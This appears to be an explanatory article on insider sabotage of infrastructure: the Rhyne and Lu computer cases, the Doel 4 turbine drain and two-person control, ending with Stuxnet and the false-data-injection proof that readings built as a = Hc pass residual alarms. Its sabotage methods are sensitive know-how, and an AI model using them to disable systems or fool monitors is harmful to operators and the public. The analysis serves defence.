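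Anyone with physical access to this equipment can tamper with it. On the evening of 29 November 2022, Robert Bullock went into a pumping station in Stoughton, Massachusetts, and turned off the pump that adds chlorine to the drinking water, so insufficiently disinfected water entered the supply. He pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release, according to *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. Prosecutors had asked for a year and a day. They called Bullock a former employee of the water department but did not specify whether he still worked there that evening.

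A water department can't remove the switch on a chlorine pump, because staff need it for repairs. It could add the kind of outlet valve described above. Someone alone in the station with tools and enough time could disable the valve too, but that would take longer than switching off the pump and require more knowledge of the plant. Bullock had to be in the building to stop one pump, whereas Travnichek stopped a whole plant using his phone.

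## Two employees who sabotaged industrial companies: Eaton and a New Jersey firm

Small pumps and outlet valves limit what a hostile worker can do to drinking water. But industrial companies also depend on an ordinary computer network for orders, payroll and maintenance records, and the people who run that network can shut everyone else out. Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, did this in November 2023 and demanded a ransom. In 2019, Davis Lu, a software developer at the multinational power engineering company Eaton, locked out thousands of colleagues. Unlike Boden and Travnichek, who attacked after leaving their jobs, Rhyne and Lu prepared their sabotage while still employed.

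### What an administrator can do

A large company usually keeps a central list of its users, called a directory. A server, the domain controller, checks each login against the directory. A few domain administrator accounts can change the rules for every computer and user in the organisation. Anyone who controls one of these accounts can also create and delete other accounts and reset their passwords.

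Key-based trust gives some protection against an ordinary employee because someone else can cancel the employee's key. Post Rock could have changed its pass code at any time but forgot to. Domain administrators do the cancelling, and no account in the directory ranks above theirs. They can cancel each other's keys, but a hostile administrator can do the same, so the advantage goes to whoever acts first. Companies appoint several administrators so that work can continue when one is ill, but this didn't protect the company from Rhyne, who deleted the others' accounts all at once.

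### Rhyne's scheduled tasks

Rhyne was his company's core infrastructure engineer and its expert on virtual machines, programs that imitate a whole computer. In *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne*, the FBI agent Timothy Lee (2024) set out the evidence against him. On 9 November 2023, Rhyne entered the company's headquarters at 6:55 am. At 7:38, someone using his laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including the password for a domain administrator account. On about the same day, someone set up an unauthorised virtual machine on the network. Over the next two weeks, its user repeatedly logged in to the administrator account.

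The attack came on 25 November, the Saturday after Thanksgiving. Between 7:48 and 9:45 am the user of the hidden machine scheduled about 16 tasks for a computer to run automatically. Six were due to run that day, starting at 4 pm. They would delete 13 domain administrator accounts and change the password of the one remaining, as well as the passwords of 301 ordinary users and of local administrator accounts that controlled 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. The other tasks would shut down dozens of servers over several days from 3 December.

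At 4 pm the network staff began receiving password reset notices, and soon found that all the other domain administrator accounts were gone. At 4:44 pm Rhyne emailed employees that he had deleted the backups and would shut down 40 servers a day for ten days unless the company paid 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, by 2 December.

It is unclear how much of this he carried out. Lee does not list any deletion of backups among the acts that investigators confirmed, and writes that the tasks would have caused the shutdowns. Clubic's *Il verrouille plus de 3 000 PC de son entreprise*, a French news report, says that some equipment did go down in the following days. Lee was closer to the evidence, but he was writing only to justify an arrest and did not include every fact he knew.

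Someone had opened the hidden machine from Rhyne's laptop, using his account. Browsing on the laptop stopped whenever there was browsing on the hidden machine, which suggested that one person was using both. Door records and security cameras showed Rhyne arriving at headquarters minutes before the logins, and on days when he was not there, the connection came from his home internet address. The hidden machine, the locked accounts and the email account used to send the ransom demand all had the same password. The user of the hidden machine had searched the web for a way to clear Windows logs, but clearing them would not have erased the camera footage. As at Maroochy, investigators made their case by matching records from separate sources.

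Rhyne pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026 to extortion and to intentionally damaging a protected computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026). Extortion carries a maximum sentence of five years, and the computer damage offence carries ten. Clubic reports that the court sentenced him on 28 September to 32 months in prison, and Townsend (2026) reported the same term in October in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*.

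### Lu's kill switch

Lu had worked at Eaton since November 2007. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025). He was a developer, not a network administrator, but his code ran on servers the company used every day and could lock out every user.

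By 4 August 2019 Lu had installed code that crashed servers by repeatedly starting new threads without ending them, until the servers ran out of capacity. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. A third piece of code, the kill switch, would lock out all users if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

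On 9 September 2019 Eaton asked Lu to hand in his laptop and disabled his account. The kill switch ran and affected thousands of users around the world. One Justice Department release says the company had placed him on leave, while another, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, says it had dismissed him. Both give October as the end of his employment, so leave seems more likely.

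Following the usual procedure and withdrawing access promptly would have stopped Travnichek, but Lu wrote his code to run when Eaton withdrew his access. If Eaton had left Lu's account open, the code would not have run, but an angry developer would have kept his access. Withdrawing a person's access also does not remove the programs that person has left behind. Lu's code kept working after his login stopped, so its permissions did not depend on his account.

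Before closing a developer's account, a company can have someone else list the programs and scheduled jobs the developer wrote, and any others that refer to the account. It can also disable the account on a test copy of its systems first to see what breaks. These checks are worth doing even when the developer is honest, because a nightly job that runs under a personal login will fail when that login is disabled. A company that dismisses someone for misconduct may have an hour to do a check that takes a week, so it needs to keep the list up to date for all its developers.

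Eaton had some warning, because the servers crashed on 4 August, 36 days before the kill switch ran. *Developer gets 4 years for activating network “kill switch”* (Belanger, 2025) reports that investigators traced the endless loops to a computer using Lu's identity, and from there to a server that only he could access, where they found the rest of the malicious code. Belanger does not date these steps. If Eaton already suspected Lu when it asked for his laptop, it might have searched that server first.

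On the day he handed in the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it unrecoverable. The 2021 indictment alleged a loss of at least $5,000, the threshold in the federal law, and at sentencing prosecutors put the loss at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025. He asked for a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had ambushed him with key evidence. *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial* (Salvatore, 2025) reports that the judge refused because the evidence was not "material". In August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, though he had asked for 18 months, and left the restitution amount for later.

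### Dividing the administrator's job

Separation of duties means dividing sensitive work so that nobody can complete a harmful sequence of steps alone. For example, the clerk who approves an invoice does not also send the payment. Two-person control instead requires two people to agree to the same action.

Rhyne specialised in virtual machines, and the company could have left the directory to other staff. He could still have done serious damage by shutting down the virtual servers he looked after, but his colleagues would have kept their accounts and could have closed his. The company would also have had to restrict access to the password spreadsheet, because anyone who could open it could become a domain administrator, whatever their job. If each administrator had needed a personal account and a physical token to log in, a copied password would not have been enough.

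Companies can also separate monitoring the network from administering it. Rhyne created his first task at about 8:12 am and the first tasks ran at 4 pm, so the company had nearly eight hours to find them. An automatic alert about new tasks on the domain controller could have gone to a colleague or outside firm with no power to change the network. Someone would have had to read it on a holiday weekend. The alert would also have had to leave the domain controller at once, because an administrator can alter records kept there.

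The hidden virtual machine had been on the network for about 16 days by then. Comparing the running machines with a list of approved ones would have exposed it, but Rhyne was the natural person to keep that list, just as Gallo was the natural person to check the laptop at Discovery Bay. Someone other than the administrator has to do the comparison, even if they know less about virtual machines.

Some companies use software that holds back a dangerous command until a second administrator approves it. A hostile administrator may be able to turn that software off first if it runs on the domain they control, so it has to run on a separate system with a different administrator. Two people could still conspire, but one could no longer do everything alone. Firms with only one or two computer staff will find this hard, and may have to pay an outside company to provide the second administrator.

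### A second reader for the code

Code review requires another developer to read each change before it goes into use. A reviewer who saw Lu's function, which locked out every user when one named employee's account closed, would have had good reason to question him about it.

Review would probably have caught this code because Lu named it after himself. But it might miss the work of a more careful saboteur, who could choose a dull name or spread the function across several harmless-looking changes. A reviewer who likes and trusts the author may also only skim the code.

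Code review also does nothing if the author can skip it. Lu's malicious code was on a server that only he could access, so a review rule would have depended on his obeying it. More than one person should be able to inspect any server that matters to thousands of users. The company would also have needed to combine review with separation of duties, so that Lu wrote the code, a colleague approved it, and the production servers accepted only approved code, installed by a system that Lu could not alter.

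Rhyne's tasks were in effect short programs, but a review process for software releases would not have covered an administrator typing instructions directly into a server. A company can also require a written request for every change to a domain controller. This rule would not have blocked Rhyne, but whoever read the alerts could have seen that his 16 tasks matched no request and investigated them.

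### Backups and recovery accounts that an administrator cannot reach

Administrators usually manage the backups too, so a hostile one can destroy both a company's data and its means of recovery. The company can keep a copy in storage that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting it for a fixed period. It can also keep a copy on tapes or disks that staff disconnect and lock away, so that a person working remotely cannot reach it. The owner of the time-locked storage might still be able to close the account or change the clock, so the company should give that role to someone who does not run the main network.

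The protection period has to be longer than the saboteur's preparation. Investigators dated the malicious activity on Rhyne's network from about 8 November to 25 November, or 17 days. If the storage had protected copies for 14 days, the oldest protected copy on the day of the attack would have dated from 11 November, and a restored system might have included the hidden machine. With 30 days of protection, the company could have restored a copy from 26 October, before any of the known activity.

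Protected backups would also have weakened Rhyne's bargaining position. He told employees that the backups were gone, and a company that cannot quickly check such a claim may pay even if it is false. A copy held by someone else would have let the company disprove the claim that same evening.

They would have helped less at Eaton. The company could have restored the profile files that Lu deleted, but his sabotage began in 2018, so a server backup from the summer of 2019 might have restored his code too. To recover from malicious code, a company needs a checked copy of its software as well as a copy of its data.

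Neither kind of backup lets people log in again if nobody controls the directory. For that, a company needs a recovery account, an administrator account that staff never use in normal work. If it is an ordinary entry in the directory, a domain administrator can delete it with the rest, as Rhyne's tasks would have done, so the company needs a way to regain access that does not depend on the live directory, such as an offline copy of the directory and a sealed password that opens it. With such a copy and password, Rhyne's colleagues could have rebuilt their accounts and cancelled the shutdowns planned for 3 December. At Eaton, a login that did not pass through the system Lu had sabotaged would have let staff reach the servers and remove the code.

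A recovery account is itself very powerful, and its holder could turn hostile. A company can reduce the danger by splitting the password between two people, keeping each half in a different safe and alerting several managers whenever somebody uses the account. It also has to rehearse the recovery, because the stored password may have stopped working.

### How typical the two cases are

In other, similar prosecutions, the attackers had mostly left the company before they struck. Jason Cornish resigned from the US arm of the Japanese drugmaker Shionogi and then used administrative passwords from his old job to wipe out much of its computer infrastructure, according to Fierce Pharma's *Ex-Shionogi employee sentenced for hacking*. He received 41 months in prison and had to pay more than $800,000. At the industrial supplier Grainger, Soybel used passwords stolen from former co-workers to delete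 millions of records from July 2016 onwards and disrupt machines that dispense tools and safety equipment, the U.S. Department of Justice reports. Grainger spent at least $300,000 on its response. Maxwell Schultz, a dismissed contractor, caused more than $860,000 in losses and used another employee's account to hide his identity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network*. In all three cases, closing the attacker's personal account would not have been enough to stop him.

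The best-known search for patterns in such cases is a 2005 study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes banking and telecommunications. The study, by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Secret Service, covers 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 and draws on investigators' files, court records and interviews. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Most attacked remotely, and most used compromised accounts, shared accounts or secret ones they had created. The attacks usually followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, and most of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried people around them. In most cases the organisation noticed only when a system failed or behaved oddly, as happened at Eaton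 and at Rhyne's company.

On this evidence, Rhyne and Lu belong to the smaller group who attacked, or prepared their attacks, from inside. The study's age matters because remote work and central directories have spread since 2002, but its method matters more. It started from people who had committed sabotage, so it could not show how many employees with the same access and grievances did nothing. Sabotage is rare compared with dismissals, so a manager who treated every aggrieved administrator as a likely saboteur would nearly always be wrong.

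The share of incidents attributed to insiders depends heavily on who reports them. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* attributed 35 per cent of breaches to insiders in its 2024 edition, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Verizon had begun to include more organisations that receive legally required breach reports, which added many more breaches caused by errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Most of the insider breaches were mistakes of this kind. The report also counts only incidents that exposed data, so it would omit an attack that locked people out without disclosing anything, as Rhyne's apparently did.

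All these numbers exclude sabotage that nobody discovered or reported. An employer may prefer to dismiss a saboteur quietly, and a deliberate fault can be mistaken for a bad installation, as happened for weeks at Maroochy. The saboteurs who end up in court are probably also clumsier than the rest. Rhyne used the same password for his hidden machine and his ransom email, and Lu put his initials in his code. If an administrator avoided such mistakes and cleared the logs, the company might record only an unexplained server failure.

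## The drained turbine at the Doel 4 nuclear plant, 2014, and the two-person rule

On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium, and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine ran without oil, and the reactor stayed off for four and a half months. Unlike Rhyne and Lu, who left traces on the computers they used for their sabotage, the saboteur at Doel needed only permission to be in the room and no computer. Nobody has established who it was.

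### Thirty-seven minutes

At Doel, steam from the reactor spins a turbine that drives a generator. The turbine's shaft turns on a film of oil. Because the oil can also feed a fire, the plant had an emergency drain that could quickly empty all 65,000 litres into a separate reservoir. According to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, someone opened the drain's valve without orders.

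VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that the oil ran out in 37 minutes. The plant shut down automatically, but the turbine could not stop in time and its shaft seized, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. All the damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant.

The saboteur had also turned round the sign that showed the valve's position, so that it still read "closed". This was a manual form of false data injection, meant to mislead any colleague who checked. PBS's *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security* describes the valve as locked, and World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) adds that it was undamaged. If both are right, the saboteur probably had the key or knew where to find it.

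A waterworks can leave an overflow pipe within anyone's reach because the pipe can only lower the level in a tank. The drain at Doel was just as simple and needed no password either, but it protected the turbine during a fire and could wreck it at any other time. Engineers who rely on a physical device to limit an insider also have to ask what happens if someone uses it at the wrong time.

Electrabel, the plant's operator, had the 1,700-tonne turbine repaired in Germany for 30 million euros, according to Business Recorder. About 600 people worked on it, and the reactor restarted on 19 December, 136 days after the sabotage. BRF puts the repair and the lost production together at nearly 140 million euros. Some later reports give about 100 million for the repair alone, but that figure probably includes lost income, because both reports from December 2014 give 30 million.

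### An investigation with too many suspects

Experts from Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), inspected the site and concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention", Nuclear Engineering International reported that month. Electrabel filed a criminal complaint, and the case soon moved to the federal prosecutor, who handles terrorism. In December the head of Belgium's threat-analysis body said that investigators were focusing on terrorism and that he thought someone had prepared the act for a long time, but prosecutors would neither confirm nor rule out terrorism.

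No camera covered the valve. The badge system didn't help much either, because the plant had not systematically matched each person's access rights to their job, and too many people could have been in the area. Investigators in Rhyne's case could compare door records, camera footage and computer logs, but those at Doel had no second record to narrow down the long list of people with permission to be there.

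Investigators found signs of other sabotage, including locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. BRF reports two attempts on pumps in the weeks before August. If managers had recognised these as sabotage, they might have installed cameras in time. But a stopped pump usually has an innocent explanation, and the engineers at Maroochy also assumed one at first.

Five years later the police published a composite portrait of a white man in dark clothes and glasses, which might have been safety goggles. Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* quotes prosecutors as saying that he "must be an employee or a subcontractor" and reports that others may have helped him. Dozens of people called with tips. The investigating magistrate finished in 2021 without charging anyone, and left the federal prosecutor to decide whether the evidence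 against "certain persons" justified sending them to court. According to BRF, the case was closed in 2022 and was still unsolved ten years after the sabotage.

In a book published for that anniversary, the energy expert Alex Polfliet argued that the plant had a security problem. Two of its workers had left for Syria in 2012 to join the Islamic State group, he said, and in the months after the sabotage Doel dismissed several staff over security concerns, by some accounts about 60. BRF calls this worrying but says it proves nothing, and notes that nobody ever claimed responsibility. A worker with a grudge against management would fit the known facts equally well.

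### The limits of vetting

The Brussels Times reports that the saboteur had a legitimate reason to be near the valve, so the plant had at some point decided to trust this person. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor and former White House adviser, and Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, collected past failures of such trust at banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. They describe organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite and that therefore conclude insider threats happen elsewhere. After death threats in 1984, officials strengthened the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's guard against outside attackers, but she was killed by two of her own bodyguards, one of them her personal favourite.

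Background checks can reinforce this mistake. A check covers a person's past, but many insiders turn hostile only after years in the job. Leonid Smirnov had spent many years at a Russian nuclear institute in Podolsk before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A check also can't predict whether somebody will threaten an employee's family.

Bunn and Sagan also doubt that managers can rely on people to report a change in a colleague, because reporting is unpleasant and often brings extra work. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members that they were brothers, "but if a holy war comes, look out". Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. He was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

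Bunn (2021) later used Doel 4 as an example in a lecture, noting that staff see an insider as a friend and so miss the warning signs. The regulator has since tried to make vetting continuous. FANC (2024) advises nuclear operators on monitoring staff and contractors after the initial screening and lists signs that could indicate a change in behaviour.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends similar follow-up in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), which is not binding on states. The guide advises operators to reassess people periodically, and to check network administrators and people who handle nuclear material more often than personnel staff. If someone's circumstances change, managers can reduce that person's access until a new assessment. The guide also notes that national law may restrict such checks. These measures reduce the number of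 hostile insiders but do not eliminate them, so a plant still needs a way to stop those who remain.

### What changed at Doel

FANC imposed stricter measures on both Belgian nuclear sites, Doel and Tihange, including many extra cameras, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* (AFCN is FANC's French abbreviation). Electrabel's *Doel 4* lists more cameras, additional locks on major installations, stricter access controls, areas that staff may no longer enter, and security training for everyone. According to The Brussels Times, the plant introduced a "four eyes" system, which requires at least two staff to be present in strategic areas, only after the sabotage.

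A camera would probably have identified the saboteur, and the prospect of being identified might have deterred them. Otherwise, it could have saved the turbine only if someone had been watching the picture and understood it within minutes. An extra lock still requires trusting whoever on the staff holds the key. Closing areas to people who don't need to enter them does more, since it reduces the number of possible saboteurs and, afterwards, the number of suspects.

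Of these measures, only the four-eyes rule is based on the assumption that someone authorized to be in the room may be hostile.

### What two-person control requires

Two-person control requires that both people are authorised, that both understand the action well enough to recognise a wrong one, and that either can stop it. The IAEA's version for areas with nuclear material adds that the two must have an unobstructed view of each other and of the material. Each must also be trained to detect incorrect procedures and able to report them in time.

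A rule that nobody may be alone in a room is weaker than a two-person rule, because the second person may not recognize sabotage. If a turbine fitter enters with a cleaner, opens the drain valve and says it is routine, the cleaner has no way of knowing better, but a second fitter would. The oil at Doel took 37 minutes to drain, so a competent partner would probably have had time to close the valve or call the control room, at least if the saboteur did not use force.

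Plants can give the second person a veto in two ways. They can make the action physically impossible without both people, as with a vault that has two locks and a different holder for each key, or they can let one person act while the other watches and intervenes. Cryptographers can achieve the first by splitting a digital key. Two locks are stronger, but they would be a bad choice for a fire drain, because a worker facing burning oil can't wait for a colleague with the second key. The IAEA warns against security measures that compromise safety. For this valve, a watching partner is the better option, perhaps with a sensor that, regardless of what the sign shows, sounds an alarm in the control room whenever the valve moves.

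Rhyne's employer could have used separation of duties to divide up its administrators' work, but the same measure would have done little at Doel 4, because opening a valve is a single step.

### Fifty people with access

A simple calculation shows how much a second person can help. Suppose 50 people can enter the turbine hall, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year. Nobody knows the real rate, so this figure is only an illustration.

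- nobody turns hostile: 0.999^50 = 95.12%
- exactly one does: 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 = 4.76%
- at least one does: 100% − 95.12% = 4.88%
- at least two do: 4.88% − 4.76% = 0.12%

If one hostile person is enough to wreck the turbine, the plant runs a risk of about 4.9 per cent a year. If it takes two, the risk is 0.12 per cent, about 40 times lower.

This assumes that the second person always pays attention. If the partner approves without looking 30 per cent of the time, a lone insider succeeds in 0.3 × 4.9 per cent of years, or about 1.5 per cent. That is about a third of the risk with no rule, but 12 times the risk from two hostile people. In this example, conspiracy becomes the larger danger only if partners approve fewer than about 1 in 40 bad actions without looking.

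Even the 1.5 per cent figure is too low if the insider can choose the partner. The 30 per cent might mean that everyone is careless now and then, or that 15 of the 50 staff never look. In the second case, an insider who knows colleagues' habits can wait for a shift with one of the 15, and the risk rises back towards 4.9 per cent. A plant can prevent this by drawing the pairs at random shortly before the work starts. The insider then has a 30 per cent chance of a careless partner, and must decide whether to act without being sure they have one.

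### Collusion and coercion

The figure of 0.12 per cent also depends on people turning hostile independently, and they often don't. One insider can recruit another, or a single grievance can affect a whole team. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. If one hostile insider in ten had a partner, the yearly risk of a hostile pair would be about 0.5 per cent, four times as high. In a survey of nuclear security experts that they cite, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Prosecutors suspected that more than one person may have been involved at Doel, and if they were right, the two-person rule might have failed there.

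Random pairing gives only limited protection against conspirators. Among 50 people, two particular people would work together on about one shift in 49, but over 200 shifts the chance that they meet at least once is about 98 per cent. Conspirators can therefore wait for a shift together, but they can't plan it in advance, and they have to keep the secret until it comes.

Coercion can also defeat the two-person rule when neither person is hostile. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by holding hostage the families of the two managers needed to open the vault. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. The thieves knew in advance whose families to threaten, which would have been much harder if the bank had named the second manager only on the day.

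### Rank, habit and cost

The two-person rule gives a junior technician a veto, but the technician may not dare to use it against a supervisor for fear of losing a promotion. The IAEA lists authority over other employees, along with access and knowledge, among the advantages an insider can have. Managers can pair people of similar rank, or from departments with different bosses, and give the second person someone outside the chain of command to call. The IAEA also wants staff to be able to report suspicions without fear of discipline. These measures will quickly stop working if managers complain about the delay every time someone refuses.

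Habit is harder to deal with because it grows when nothing goes wrong. The IAEA warns that the two-person rule fails if the two people become complacent, for example through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate the teams. Guards at Y-12, a Tennessee complex that stores weapons-grade uranium, had a new detection system that gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences, set off several detectors and had time to hammer on the wall of the storage building before anyone came. A reviewer who has seen a thousand legitimate requests is in much the same position as the Y-12 guards. Rotating teams helps with friendship but not with boredom, so the plant also needs to require a second person less often.

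Staffing costs support the same conclusion. Filling a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between four and five people working 38 hours each, before holidays and illness. Adding a second person to the post doubles that number. In the example above, giving five more people access would also raise the chance of at least one hostile insider from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent. Bunn and Sagan make a similar point about guards, who were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database.

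The usual reply is to reserve the rule for the few places and actions where one person could do great damage, in line with the IAEA's principle of matching protection to consequences. At Doel, a second fitter for occasional work beside the drain valve would have cost little compared with 140 million euros, but a second person on every round of a turbine hall would be harder to justify.

### Testing whether anyone ever refuses

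Bunn and Sagan sum up their advice to managers as "do not assume, always assess". A plant can start assessing its two-person control by checking its approval records. If reviewers have approved several thousand requests and refused none, either every request was sound or the reviewers were not reading them carefully. An auditor can test this by planting a request that a competent reviewer should reject, such as a work order for the wrong valve, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from carrying it out.

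A few such tests can't show that careless approval is rare. If reviewers catch 20 planted requests out of 20, the true rate of careless approval could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 40, the point at which conspiracy becomes the larger danger, the plant would need about 120 tests without a miss. A site with a handful of sensitive actions a month would need years to run that many.

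The testers also need to be independent. Until 2003 the contractor that guarded Y-12 scored "outstanding" in mock attacks and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. The US Department of Energy's inspector general then found that its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks beforehand which buildings the attackers would target. Under the two-person rule, the supervisor who assigns the pairs can tip off reviewers in the same way if that supervisor also plants the test requests and looks bad when reviewers miss one.

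## False sensor readings that a model-based alarm accepts

The saboteur at Doel 4 turned a sign round so that an open valve appeared to be closed. Similarly, Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010, falsified digital readings at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium gas by spinning it in centrifuges. Engineers can try to catch false readings by comparing them with a model of the plant, but this fails against someone who knows the model and can alter enough of the sensors.

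### What Stuxnet did

*To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the security consultant Ralph Langner (2013), describes two separate attack routines in Stuxnet. The older one recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, so the operators' screens showed normal operation. Any alarm software that used the same readings would also have found nothing wrong. The plant's own control program kept running on the recorded readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

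Langner rejects the claim, made in most accounts, that Stuxnet also replayed a recording while it changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. The speed routine, introduced in 2009, suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stopped updating. A screen that displayed those values would still have looked right, because the rotors normally run at a constant speed.

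The evidence for the code's purpose is strong because separate teams analyzed it. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), at the security company Symantec, concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operator. Langner (2011) noted that Symantec also confirmed the finding about pre-recorded readings. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues dated the oldest known version to November 2007 or earlier.

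The amount of damage Stuxnet did is less certain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought Stuxnet was a possible cause. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the code infected, and that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause. The centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a system for isolating failed ones while the rest kept running, so sabotage was easy to mistake for ordinary faults, as it was at Maroochy.

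### The reported insider

Langner writes that the early version of the code could not spread by itself, so someone had to get it into the plant by installing it on a computer or passing on an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick. He also infers from the code's detail that its designers had very precise information about the equipment.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named the person as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai. According to NL Times's summary of that report, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited him in 2005 because he had a technical background, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. He reportedly brought the code into Natanz in 2007 (Cyber Daily, *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent*, 2024).

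This account rests on newspaper reporting, and parts of it are disputed. The claim that the code arrived in a water pump he had installed comes from one of the newspaper's sources, SecurityWeek reports. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and former CIA director Michael Hayden could not confirm the story, according to SystemTek (2024). A 2019 investigation had also described a mechanic working for the AIVD, but its writers believed he was Iranian, as Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* notes.

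The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of it. A minister told parliament that secrecy law prevented a substantive answer (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen*, 2024). Another Tweede Kamer record shows that the lower house's intelligence committee met ministers on 18 January and saw no reason for further questions. Van Sabben can't confirm or deny it either, because he died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates.

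It is also unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was carrying. If he didn't, he had no hostile intent for a background check or an observant colleague to discover. A partner assigned under a two-person rule would have seen an engineer installing equipment, which was his job.

### How a model-based alarm works

One form of model-based detection compares a digital twin's predictions with the real readings. According to a survey published by NIST, readings that do not fit the model may result from a false command as well as a false reading.

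The mathematics is simplest for electricity grids, where Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set it out in the full version of a paper they first presented in 2009. The control centre wants to know the state of the grid, a list of quantities called x, but it only has meter readings, z. The two are related by

z = Hx + e

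H is a matrix, a table of numbers that gives the effect of each quantity in x on each meter's reading. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The last term, e, is the meters' random error.

The computer finds the state that fits the readings best, written x̂, and works out what the meters should have read if x̂ were correct, which is Hx̂. The difference between the actual and the expected readings is the residual:

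r = z − Hx̂

The computer combines the meters' differences into one number by squaring each difference, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It raises an alarm when this number is above a threshold.

Three thermometers in the same pipe read 100.1, 99.9 and 100.0 degrees. The only unknown is the true temperature, which affects all three equally, so H is a column of three ones. If the thermometers are equally good, the best estimate is the average, 100.0. The readings differ from it by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the size of the residual is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14.

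Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. If each thermometer has a typical random error of 0.1 degrees, the statistical test that Liu and colleagues describe gives a threshold of 0.30 for one false alarm in 100 checks. With a check every minute, that would be about 14 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. A threshold of about 0.51 would reduce them to one a year.

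Now suppose an insider wants the control room to believe that the pipe is 10 degrees hotter than it is.

| Thermometers raised by 10 degrees | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.1, 99.9, 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.14 |
| The first | 110.1, 99.9, 100.0 | 103.3 | 8.3 |
| The first and second | 110.1, 109.9, 100.0 | 106.7 | 8.2 |
| All three | 110.1, 109.9, 110.0 | 110.0 | 0.14 |

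Altering one or two of the three thermometers sets off the alarm at either threshold. The residual shows only that the readings disagree, so when two are altered, an engineer who trusted the majority would throw out the only unaltered thermometer. When all three are wrong by the same amount, the readings agree as well as they did before, and there is no alarm.

### Why the false readings pass

Liu and colleagues proved that this holds for any system of the form z = Hx + e. Suppose the insider adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is the error the insider wants in the estimate. The calculation then goes as follows:

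- false readings: z + Hc
- new estimate: x̂ + c
- new residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The terms with c cancel, leaving the residual unchanged. The false readings are the ones the meters would have given if the state of the grid had really changed by c, so the alarm does not detect them. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the false readings pass any threshold that the true ones pass.

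For the thermometers, c is 10 and Hc is 10 for each of the three, so the insider must alter all three. In larger systems, the share of sensors the insider must alter is often much smaller. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, and found that altering 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into the estimate of one quantity, because each quantity affects only the meters near it.

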